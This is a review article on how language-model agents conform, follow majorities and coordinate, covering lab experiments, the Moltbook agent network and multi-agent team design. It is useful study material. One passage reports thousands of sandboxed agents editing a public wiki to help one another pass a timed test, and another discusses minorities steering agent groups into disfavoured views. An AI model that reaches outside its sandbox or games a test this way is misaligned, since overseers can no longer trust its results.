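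This suggests that different models could often coordinate in a simple game, but it does not predict which option a mixed population would choose. With Llama 3.1, a modest difference in how agents reacted to two mismatches helped decide all 40 runs. If Qwen agents, which settle on "her" among themselves, met GPT agents, which settle on "his", the result might depend on how many there were of each, which agents met, or how readily each model switched. Agents running on a model that was slow to switch might act like a committed minority without being told to.

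## When does following the majority bring agreement, and when error?

In the naming game, an agent meets one partner at a time, but on a shared message board it might see what everyone has chosen and join the larger side. In a study posted in 2024 and published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia tested whether language models follow the majority in this way.

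Each group started evenly split between two letters. At each step, the software picked one agent at random and showed it a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the letter each one supported. The agent then chose which letter to support. The prompt offered no reward and included no request to agree. The agents had no memory, even of their own previous choice. The software also swapped the letters at random between steps, so that a model's bias toward one of them couldn't decide the outcome.

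*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) covers five Claude models (Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet), four GPT models (GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o) and Llama 3 70B. In groups of 50, each agent made about ten choices. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached full agreement, while GPT-3.5 Turbo groups never did and stayed close to an even split. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its ranking of models.

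### The majority force

Count each agent that supports the first option as +1 and each that supports the second as −1, and let *m* be the average. In a group of 50 that is split 30 to 20, *m* = (30 − 20) ÷ 50 = 0.2. The probability that an agent then chooses the first option is close to

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent follows the more common choice. If β is 0, the agent ignores the others and is equally likely to choose either option. With *m* = 0.2, an agent joins the majority 69% of the time if β is 2, but only 55% of the time if β is 0.5.

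Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the rest while heat disturbs the alignment. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that it fitted all ten models, with only β differing between models. But the fit depends somewhat on the wording of the prompt. For Llama 3 70B, the formula describes the responses badly for two of five versions.

The formula shows when a small majority will grow. Agents that choose again have an average opinion of 2P(*m*) − 1, which equals tanh(β*m*). If β is 0.5 and *m* starts at 0.2, the new average is 0.10, so the majority shrinks by half. If β is 1.5, the average rises to 0.29, then to 0.41 and 0.55 as the whole group chooses again and again. It stops rising when

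*m* = tanh(β*m*)

For β = 1.5, the group settles at about *m* = 0.86, a split of 93% to 7%. When *m* is small, tanh(β*m*) is almost the same as β*m*, so a small majority grows only if β is greater than 1. If β is less than 1, the group always drifts back to an even split.

### From a large majority to full agreement

A majority force just above 1 produces a lasting majority but not full agreement. Suppose all the other agents agree, so that *m* = 1. An agent still picks the other option with probability 1 ÷ (e<sup>2β</sup> + 1), which is roughly e<sup>−2β</sup>. In a group of *N* agents, about *N*e<sup>−2β</sup> therefore dissent at any one time. This number falls to one when

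β = ½ ln *N*

A group of 50 needs a majority force of about 1.96, and a group of 1,000 needs 3.45. The table gives the number of dissenters once a group has settled down:

| Majority force β | Share in the majority | Dissenters among 50 | Dissenters among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25 | 500 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 3.5 | 71 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.1 | 21 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.02 | 0.3 |

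If a group has one dissenter on average, it will often have none, so it soon reaches full agreement. If it has 21 on average and they dissent independently, the chance of having none at a given moment is less than one in a billion.

The force a group needs to agree rises with its size, while the force De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured fell with size for most models, and the critical group size is where the two meet. The time to reach agreement grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents in groups below that size, but exponentially in larger groups, which in practice never agree. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) gives the critical size as around 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest tested, so the study found no upper limit for them.

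The formula implies that a group slightly beyond its critical size would still have a large majority. At 30 agents, Llama 3's critical size, the required force is 1.7, which corresponds to a majority of about 96%, and a slightly larger group would have a slightly smaller majority. The majority would disappear only if the force fell to 1. This is much milder than the outcome described in AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a University of Konstanz press release, in which a group beyond its critical size splits into two factions that each stick to their decision. The dissenters would not form a faction, because agents that forget their own choices take turns at dissenting.

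A 96% majority is as good as full agreement for some purposes, but a single dissenter can cause trouble in tasks such as choosing a data format that every agent must be able to read.

### Why the force weakens in larger groups

GPT-3.5 Turbo had hardly any majority force, even in small groups, although it could usually identify the majority in a long list. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether models fail to follow the majority because they have trouble reading long lists, since an agent in a group of 1,000 has to notice which letter is more common among 999 entries. They asked the models to name the most frequent letter in a list. On lists of 501 letters with a fairly close split, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%.

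In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) added the exact count of each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt. With the counts, the majority force no longer fell as the list of opinions grew, and Itkin concludes that reading the list was the bottleneck. But when Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its answers didn't get worse with longer lists either. The model may be able to find the majority in a long list, but fail to do so reliably when the prompt only asks it to choose an opinion.

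This would also help to explain why large populations usually agree in the naming game, where Flint and colleagues found only a few exceptions. Each agent in the game remembers its last few meetings, and it remembers the same number whether the population is ten or 10,000.

Itkin also measured newer models. The majority force of Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 did not fall as group size increased, and DeepSeek's stayed at about 1.9, so Itkin reports no critical size for these three models. The critical size is about 900 for GPT-4o and about 1,600 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3.

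These limits are not comparable with the earlier ones because Itkin counts a group as coordinated if β is above 1, which ensures only a lasting majority. The stricter test requires a force of at least ½ ln *N*, so a constant force of 1.9 can coordinate only about 45 agents (e<sup>3.8</sup>). DeepSeek groups therefore have no size limit if a few dissenters are acceptable, but a rather low one otherwise. The difference in definition probably also explains much of the gap between the GPT-4o limits of 80 and 900. Itkin adds that the newer method overestimates the force in small groups.

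De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured the majority force in three more models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500. The force stayed level or rose slightly as the groups grew. The weakening that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found therefore seems to be specific to certain models, most of them old, rather than true of groups in general.

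### The comparison with human groups

The Konstanz press release describes the critical size as an AI version of Dunbar's number, which it puts at 150 to 200 people. On this view, the best models of 2024 could already organise themselves in larger groups than humans can.

Dunbar's number is a disputed estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain. The agents had no relationships to maintain, since they knew only a random name and a letter for each other agent. They also received a complete and current list of everyone's choices, which would make agreement much easier for people too. A crowd of 10,000 could settle on one of two letters quickly if a scoreboard showed which was ahead and everyone was willing to follow the majority. A fair comparison would give people the same list and the same question.

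De Marzo's claims are more cautious than those in the press release. In Dolan's article, De Marzo calls majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself" and warns against concluding that agents can already collaborate on complex tasks. The agents in the experiment had no work to divide and did not have to reason about each other's intentions. De Marzo expects that goals and rewards would make coordination easier, which is plausible if agents are rewarded for agreeing but much less plausible if different agents gain from different options.

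### Giving a wrong answer with the group

The choice between letters in these experiments had no correct answer, so following the majority could do no harm. When there is a correct answer, the majority is useful evidence only if its members judged for themselves rather than copying each other.

In a classic experiment from the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of a line after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), people went along with the actors about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time if a single ally gave the right answer.

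*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted this test for twelve open models that can process images. The models matched lines, colours or numbers of dots to a reference. Bellina and colleagues kept only images that a model always judged correctly on its own. They then added wrong answers from up to ten other "participants" to the prompt and measured the probability that the model would also give the wrong answer.

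Human conformity levels off once a group includes three or four actors, but most of the models conformed more and more as the group grew. Some eventually gave the wrong answer almost every time. As with people, dissent greatly reduced conformity. In tests on Qwen2.5 32B, conformity dropped markedly when a fifth of the other answers were correct, and nearly vanished when half were.

The models also conformed more on harder images, even though they got all of these right when alone. A model's confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect. The others' supposed identity mattered more. Models followed "scientists" and "judges" more than "kids" or "chatbots", and they followed members of their own group more than outsiders, even when the group was only a letter the prompt had assigned. People also respond to group membership. *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites a 1990 experiment in which 58%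 conformed publicly to their own group and 8% to another.

The best current models may be harder to mislead than the twelve tested, which were fairly small, with at most 34 billion parameters. They also had to answer with a single letter, which left no room to reason.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model filled the gap in a sentence 100 times. In a sentence about the destruction of the rainforest, for example, GPT-6 Luna's favourite word was "relentless". The model then chose between a few words, first alone and then after reading that others had all picked the one it liked less. The table shows how many percentage points its choices moved towards that word, on average, when ten others had picked it:

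| The word the others picked | Shift |
|---|---|
| One the model often used itself | 49 |
| One it never used, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 |
| One it never used, with a partly similar meaning | 24 |
| One it never used, with a very different meaning | 0 |

One other participant already using a word was enough to move the models 22 points towards it. The shift changed little beyond five participants. With ten, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

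Much of this conformity is harmless, because several words fit the gap and choosing the popular one is not an error. The models did not adopt the others' word when it would have changed the sentence's meaning. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could still lead a model to a wrong answer through a series of small, plausible steps. Their experiment tested only single steps, so this remains a conjecture, but it is a reason to pay most attention to wrong answers that look reasonable.

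### What one dissenter can do

A single peer, rather than a majority, can be enough to change a model's answer. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) paired seven open models on three tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, answering commonsense questions and spotting sarcasm. When two models disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation and then decided again. The researchers scored the influence from 0, for no effect, to 1, for a complete reversal. Most pairs of large models scored above 0.5.

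When Gemma 27B judged a text alone, it gave that text nearly the same label every time, yet it was the most easily influenced of the large models on all three tasks. Across models and tasks, models that were more consistent alone tended to be easier to influence. A builder therefore can't identify a model that resists influence by repeatedly asking it the same question.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. On the sarcasm task, Gemma 27B always gave 92% of the texts the same label, although the true labels were split about evenly. Its consistency reflected a bias toward that label, and changing its answer would often have been an improvement. The influence scores do not distinguish between good and bad changes. In about 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task, the models became more confident in their first answer after reading the objection.

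### When discussion corrects a group

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, checked whether agents' changes of mind were for the better. They ran 9,600 groups, usually of 32 agents, on four small models. The agents either chose between two answers to a maths problem or agreed or disagreed with a political statement. Over eight rounds, the agents sent each other messages that stated a position and gave one reason for it. Some pairs of agents were friendly and others were unfriendly.

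On the maths problems, wrong majorities became right more often than right majorities became wrong, so discussion improved accuracy on average. El and colleagues fitted a more detailed version of the magnet model to the results, in which the pull between two agents could depend on who had the right answer, and found that agents with the right answer pulled harder. The reasons agents gave probably contributed to this, since a sound argument can persuade where a vote alone would not. Agents in the letter experiments could see only votes, not the reasons for them.

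The groups often drifted to the right of their starting opinions on political statements, which have no provable answer. A designer who wants a group to represent its members' views should not treat the group's final agreement as an improvement on their original opinions.

Discussion doesn't always favour the truth on factual matters either. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) measured how eight models revise their beliefs in response to others and used the results to simulate up to 10,000 agents. Populations based on four of the models confidently adopted false claims, and differences in network connectivity did not explain which populations did so. The outcome evidently depends on the model and on what the agents tell each other, so El and colleagues' result for maths may not hold in other settings.

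### Groups that lock in a view their members disfavour

De Marzo and colleagues examined what happens when agents follow the majority but also have opinions of their own. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing positions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", with the same kind of list as in the letter experiments. The formula needs one more number:

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

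Here *h* is the model's bias, which is positive if the model favours the first option. Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. An agent then picks the first option 69% of the time if the others are evenly split, but only 4% of the time if they all support the second. A group that starts out united on the second option therefore mostly stays there, with about 94% of agents supporting it, even though most of them would pick the first if the group were evenly split.

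With a bias of 0.5, the same group would escape. At first, 12% of agents would pick the favoured option. This weakens the opposing majority, so more agents switch the next time, and the majority soon collapses. In between is a threshold that depends on the majority force:

*h*<sub>c</sub> = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. If β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than *h*<sub>c</sub>, the group can get stuck. The last column below translates the threshold into a more familiar quantity:

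| Majority force β | Bias needed to escape | How often an agent with this bias picks the favoured option when the others are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

The majority force that lets large groups agree also makes it harder for them to abandon a bad choice. If the formula holds for questions with a right answer, agents with a majority force of 3 could overcome a united wrong majority only if they would be right at least 93% of the time in an evenly split group. De Marzo and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model from each of three families. The larger model usually had the stronger majority force, but the difference was pronounced in only one family.

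De Marzo and colleagues' simulations with 50 agents behaved much as the formula predicts. Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 45 of the 50 started on the second position, nearly all runs ended there. On energy, the agents returned to "renewable energy" from every starting point. Groups could get stuck on the disfavoured side of more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. When groups of each model started on the disfavoured side of 20 randomly chosen pairs, the threshold correctly separated those that stayed there from those that recovered.

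De Marzo and colleagues call this "collective misalignment", but the term covers any group that settles on the side its members disfavour. The 100 pairs include cats against dogs and pizza against pasta, and most of the others are political disputes in which neither side is a safety failure. So the 60% figure doesn't mean that Gemma groups adopt harmful values in 60% of cases. The agents also couldn't remember their own opinions or argue for them. An agent that remembered its opinion and the reasons for it might hold out for longer.

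A group that starts evenly split usually moves to the side it favours, so something has to push it to the other side. De Marzo and colleagues did this by adding stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, much like the committed minorities in the naming game. In the example about gender, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to the other side, and it stayed there after they left. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. For some pairs, fewer than five would have been enough to move a group of 50 permanently.

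These numbers are for a list on which every agent appears exactly once. But because agents respond to the opinions they see, a minority could make itself look larger by posting more often than everyone else or by getting a platform to promote its posts, as De Marzo and colleagues point out.

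## What has been observed in large open populations of agents?

In the experiments on conventions and conformity, researchers chose the model, wrote every prompt and decided what each agent could see. In an open population, many owners make those choices separately, and agents can join or leave at any time.

### From a simulated town to a public forum

The first large populations of language-model agents were simulations. In Generative Agents, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues published in 2023, 25 agents in a sandbox organised events, formed relationships and coordinated plans without being programmed to. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that language models can produce genuine social dynamics in the right environment. It adds that builders design such environments to elicit social behaviour, by giving the agents goals, memories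 and a social context.

Project Sid followed in 2024 with about 1,000 agents, and its builders presented it as a step towards an AI civilisation. Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents only, had about 65,000 members and ran for months. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), such projects showed that builders could scale up a population of agents, but not whether living in one changes its members.

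Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, let researchers study that question on a much larger scale. It works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topical communities called submolts, vote and comment on each other's posts, and reply to each other's comments. Votes earn the author "karma", and the site can also use votes to rank posts. Agents can follow one another.

Most agents reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the owner's computer. Once the owner has installed the Moltbook add-on, the agent regularly fetches a checklist from the site's server and carries it out. Since early February, it has done this every 30 minutes. It looks at the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next round. Because its regular visits follow this schedule, they aren't evidence that the agent enjoys interacting with the others.

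### Who stands behind the accounts

*The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, a public dataset, records more than a million registered agents in the first week, and Moltbook soon reported 1.5 million. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only 184,909 agents, about 12% of the registered number, had posted or commented at least once by 6 October. It also cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which traced the 1.5 million accounts to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 accounts each. Wiz found that the site had no way to check whether an account was an autonomous agent, or to stop a script from registering thousands of them.

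Zerhoudi and colleagues report a very different result. By early March they had found 106,916 accounts on the network X linked to agents' profiles, 99.99% of them to only one agent. The two counts come from different dates and cover different accounts, since Wiz included bulk registrations that may never have posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that there were no bot farms, but this is too strong. Of the linked X accounts, 98.8% had the default picture, and the median account had no followers. Someone who wanted to run 88 agents could have opened 88 such accounts. Nobody knows how many independent owners the active agents have.

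### Boom, sale and decline

At its launch peak, Moltbook had about 124,000 weekly active agents. On 10 March, Meta agreed to buy the site and bring its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Meta didn't disclose the price. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta praised the founders' way of connecting agents through "an always-on directory".

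By October the weekly number of active agents had fallen more than tenfold, and only a few tens of new agents appeared each day. The remaining agents still wrote about 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day.

Most agents stayed only briefly. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first twelve days, the median account's first and last recorded actions were two and a half minutes apart. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had stopped by the end of their 40 days of data. They count an agent as stopped after two days of silence, so some may have come back, but the long decline suggests that most did not.

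### Patterns that look human

De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. They first removed posts that spam bots had flooded, which made up 0.8% of the posts but carried about half of all the comments. The remaining posts and comments resemble human social media in several ways.

Attention is heavy-tailed, which means that a few posts receive vastly more comments than a typical one. Among the busiest posts, the number with at least *x* comments falls roughly as *x*<sup>−1.22</sup>. Of the posts with at least 100 comments, about one in 17 should therefore have at least 1,000. The figures for Reddit imply between one in five and one in eight, so the most popular posts stand out even more there. (The true share on Moltbook is probably lower than one in 17, because a curve that drops faster at the far end fits the data better.)

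Attention to a post also fades as the post ages. De Marzo and colleagues measured the percentage by which a post's comment count grows in each half hour. It falls roughly as one over the post's age, as researchers had earlier found on Twitter. The fitted exponent is −1.23, so growth at ten hours is about a seventeenth of growth at one hour, compared with a tenth if the rule were exact.

Average upvotes, however, grow with the number of comments *n* as *n*<sup>0.79</sup>, while on Reddit the exponent is about 1. A post with ten times as many comments therefore has only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times on Reddit. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, early saturation of votes, the author's standing or contentious content could explain the gap, and ruled out all four. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that the checklist had a step for commenting but,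 until March, none for upvoting. That may well explain why upvotes are scarce. It doesn't explain the exponent, because a uniform reluctance to upvote would lower the count by the same proportion for posts of every size and leave the exponent at 1.

Long threads on Moltbook are wide and shallow. In threads with 25 to 99 comments, the longest chain of replies is typically three comments deep. Depth grows as about *n*<sup>0.1</sup>, where *n* is the number of comments, so a thread with four times as many comments is about 15% deeper. Nearly all the growth comes from more agents answering the post, and few of them answer one another.

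One of the human-like patterns follows from this shallowness. When researchers divide the depth and width of threads by √*n*, where *n* is the number of comments, they find that threads with greater scaled width have less scaled depth, on Moltbook as on Reddit and Twitter. Threads can show a perfect inverse relation of this kind without any long conversations. If every thread is three deep, and a thread of 25 comments is 20 wide while one of 100 is 80 wide, the scaled depth drops from 0.6 to 0.3 as the scaled width rises from 4 to 8.

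Heavy tails, in which a few items become very popular, also have a simple explanation. A crowd that copies whatever is in front of it will produce them without any leaders or friendships. In June 2026 thousands of agents discovered that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their sandboxes, the restricted environments they worked in, and began using it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, and nobody had asked them to cooperate. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reproduces most of the resulting structure with three simple copying models, each with one adjustable number. The models account for how many agents met on a page, which pieces of names were popular, and why each page was consistent within itself but different from the others.

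### Studies that contradict one another

Several studies of Moltbook's early months disagree about what the agents were doing. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents until 28 February. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) examined who follows whom. Li and colleagues' data end on 8 February.

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
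|---|---|---|
| Do comments receive replies? | In 14% of threads (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | In 87% of threads (De Marzo and colleagues) |
| Do some agents dominate? | None for long (Li and colleagues) | A few receive nearly all upvotes (Price and colleagues) |
| Do agents follow those with high karma? | No correlation (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | Yes (*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*) |
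| Does approval change behaviour? | Not what agents write about (Li and colleagues) | Popular agents post more afterwards (Feng and colleagues) |
| Do agents enforce norms? | No evidence of it (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | They object to violations (Feng and colleagues) |

The reply figures differ because they cover different threads. The 87% is for threads with at least 25 comments, while the 14% is for all threads with at least one, including single-comment threads, which can't contain a reply to a comment.

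The two findings about dominance come from the same twelve days. Price and colleagues added up each agent's upvotes over the whole period and obtained a Gini coefficient of 0.992, on a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one agent has all the upvotes. Li and colleagues ranked agents separately for each day by the comments they attracted, giving more weight to comments from prominent agents. A handful stood out each day, but the leading agents kept changing. Both findings can be true, because if a different agent took all the attention each day, twelve agents out of thousands would have received all of it, yet none would have led for two days running. The number of agents in the daily comment network also rose from 19 to more than 23,000 within a week, so this short period is weak evidence about whether leaders would emerge in a settled population.

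Zerhoudi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.001 between karma and followers, but the result may depend on the choice of statistic. The median agent had 1 point of karma, while the top account had 235,000 from four posts. A few such accounts can dominate an ordinary correlation coefficient, so comparing ranks would be safer. *Exploring Agent Interactions* concludes that agents seek out reliable peers, but even a strong correlation wouldn't show this, because a good position in the feed could bring an agent both votes and followers.

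### Do agents respond to approval?

Li and colleagues found that approval had no visible effect on the content of agents' posts. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked which group the agent's next ten posts resembled more in meaning. The results were almost identical when they shuffled the scores among the posts. Commenting had no visible effect either. After an agent commented on a post, its own posts moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day. These tests cover only agents that posted a great deal in a short time, and those may have been the most mechanical ones.

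Feng and colleagues measured what share of an agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share averaged about 60% for the agents with the most karma and about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking. They interpret a share above half as a response to the reward.

Some of this difference would appear even if no agent responded to anything. If an agent's most popular post is equally likely to be any of its *n* posts, the expected share of its posts that come after it is (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). That is 33% for an agent with three posts and 49.5% for one with 100, so agents that post little have a lower expected share. The popular agents' extra ten points may also reflect timing rather than a response. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the proportion of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32% in early February, when the site made agents check in more often and posts multiplied.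 An agent's early posts therefore had a better chance of being its most popular.

Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents strayed further from their profile descriptions after their most upvoted post. The dates matter to this result because on 9 February, the day after Li and colleagues' data end, 96% of all new posts were commands for minting tokens in a home-made cryptocurrency scheme. An agent that joined in would have strayed from its profile whether or not anyone had upvoted it.

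The two studies don't strictly conflict, because an agent could post more without changing its subject. But only Li and colleagues compared their result on approval with what chance would produce, so their evidence is better.

### Complaints without penalties

Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts within 189 communities and used a language model to judge whether each group reflected a clear norm. At least one group passed this test in 130 of the communities. The test is loose, because a recurring kind of post may be a norm, a template or the output of one script, and even the minting commands passed.

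In communities devoted to other subjects, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the minting, 305 of which objected to it. One agent protested that there were "zero actual conversations" left. Some objections came from communities that the minting had not reached. These agents, or their owners, evidently had expectations about how others should behave, which are part of what makes a norm.

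But the complaints had almost no effect. The data contain about 597,000 minting posts, nearly 2,000 for every complaint, and a complaint has no consequences for the offender. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for penalties and found hardly any. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments had received a downvote. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material collected 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

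### What the site's instructions explain

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that much of this behaviour came from the checklist. They recovered old versions of the site's instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes. They conclude that hard limits work at once, while agents ignore general advice until it becomes a step in the checklist.

The idea is plausible, since every agent that follows the checklist fetches the same file, but the individual comparisons support it less than they appear to. On 14 February the site banned cryptocurrency promotion in its main community, and the daily number of these posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167. Their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so all other posts must have dropped by about 79% at the same time. Most of the decrease was therefore probably unrelated to the ban.

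On 8 February the site limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments on their first day. Average first-day activity then fell from 33 actions to four. Posts per agent hardly changed, so comments must have dropped to well under one per agent, although the limit allowed 20. The minting wave began the next day, and accounts created for minting had no reason to comment.

Around 1 March the site rewrote the whole checklist. It told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. It also made replying to activity on their own posts the first priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part stayed at about 13%. This doesn't fit the rule very well, because the agents apparently followed the vaguer instruction but not the more definite one. Only four days of data follow the change, and there was no comparison group. Sending the new file to half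 the agents a week later would have made the effect much clearer.

### Does the activity achieve anything?

By most measures, the agents engaged little with one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 59.6% of posts received no comments. When a post did receive comments, the first arrived after a median of 55 seconds. In 91.4% of threads the original poster never joined the discussion, and a program trained to recognise arguments found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of comments. The program was trained on human debates, so it may have missed connections that human readers would see.

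Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for agents solving technical problems together. Out of 60,045 technical threads up to 20 February, 164 met their definition of collaboration, which required at least three agents, five comments and half an hour. They scored each thread from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for containing code, 0.3 for the quality of the comments, and 0.2 each for tests and valid syntax. Only 11 of the 164 (6.7%) reached 0.5, and the collaborative threads scored on average 0.88 standard deviations below similar threads by a single agent.

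Yee and Koh warn that the problems in collaborative threads were probably harder. The scoring also limits a thread without code to a score of 0.3, so three agents who found a bug by discussing it in words would count as a failure. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence that collaboration makes agents worse. It better supports the finding that sustained collaboration was rare, at 0.3% of technical threads, although the half-hour minimum excluded any problem that agents solved quickly.

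Yee and Koh also traced phrases that spread from agent to agent, and counted 8.6 million "adoptions". Some phrases may have been as short as two words. Agents that share a model often write the same two words without having read each other, so the count cannot show that the agents influenced one another.

### Is Moltbook a society?

Moltbook is a society in Horling and Lesser's broad sense. It is open, and its agents share an environment and are all subject to the site's rules, such as posting limits. It has also persisted even though most of its members have not stayed. But it lacks most of what makes a society useful to its members.

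Agents form few lasting relationships. Three studies, covering different periods and using different definitions, find that only about 1% to 3% of links between commenters and authors run both ways. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 22% for Twitter and 30% to 60% for other human communities. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook directly with Reddit and finds fewer mutual exchanges on Moltbook and less difference in content between its communities. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) likens the site to a collection of blogs and finds little evidence of durable commitments or memory.

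The agents also make little use of a common memory. The site stores their posts, but Li and colleagues found no sign that the agents shared knowledge of which users or posts were important. They published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one of those received valid recommendations. The lack of replies is weak evidence, since most posts on Moltbook went unanswered, but the poor quality of the replies is stronger evidence. It is less clear whether individual agents remember their own past. Li and colleagues say that agents have memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say that nothing persists between sessions. This may depend on how each owner has set up the agent.

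Agents have a numerical reputation score, karma, but it hardly correlates with how much they contribute. Registering a new agent takes a single request, so a bad reputation is easy to discard. Agents rarely use the downvote, their only sanction, which leaves enforcement to the site. They also have no roles with duties. Yee and Koh sorted 93.5% of agents into a barely active periphery and labelled others "initiators" or "curators", but these labels only describe what an agent did, and other agents could not require it to keep doing so.

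The agents on the wiki had no memory of their own and ran for an hour, yet they used a shared record to help one another because they all faced the same test. Moltbook's agents had a far larger record but no common task, so their limited social life may reflect a lack of reasons to cooperate more than a lack of ability.

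## Which organisation suits a team of language-model agents with a common goal?

Unlike Moltbook's agents, a team with a common goal has to settle who does what. Its builder can assign the roles, appoint an agent to assign them, or let the agents decide among themselves.

### Free choice of role, in a fixed order

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared such arrangements in about 25,000 runs of synthetic office tasks, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. The main results concern four protocols:

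- **Coordinator:** one agent analyses the task and gives every other agent a role, and they then work in parallel.
- **Sequential:** the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads everything its predecessors have produced, then picks its own role or sits out.
- **Broadcast:** all agents announce the role they intend to take, read one another's announcements and then decide.
- **Shared:** the agents can see who did what in earlier tasks, and all choose their roles at the same moment.

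A separate language model scored each result from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Dochkina divided the sum by 16, so final scores run from 0.25 to 1.

| Protocol | Eight agents, GPT-4.1-mini | Sixteen agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | 0.503 | – |

With Claude, Sequential scored 14.0 out of 16 and Coordinator scored 12.3, a 14% lead for Sequential. Its lead was about 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

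Dochkina presents this as self-organisation beating designed hierarchy, although the order of turns was itself designed. Agents had the most freedom under Shared and did worst there, partly because agents that choose roles at the same time duplicate one another's. Sequential avoids this by letting each agent see finished work. It might also help because the last of sixteen agents can improve on what the other fifteen wrote. One agent that revised its own answer fifteen times might do as well, but Dochkina reports no such comparison.

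Dochkina also reports that weak models do better under rigid structure. With eight agents, Claude scored 0.594 when it chose its roles and 0.574 when they were fixed, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 when it chose them and 0.574 when they were fixed. But GLM-5 is also one of the "strong" models that did better under Sequential than under Coordinator, and so did GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Weak models plausibly need more guidance, but these results are thin evidence for it.

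Increasing team size from 64 agents to 256 barely changed the score, from 0.964 to 0.967, at 4.6 times the cost, and about 45% of the 256 agents did not take part. These were the easiest tasks, though, and scores so close to 1 leave little room for a larger team to do better.

### One agent against four kinds of team

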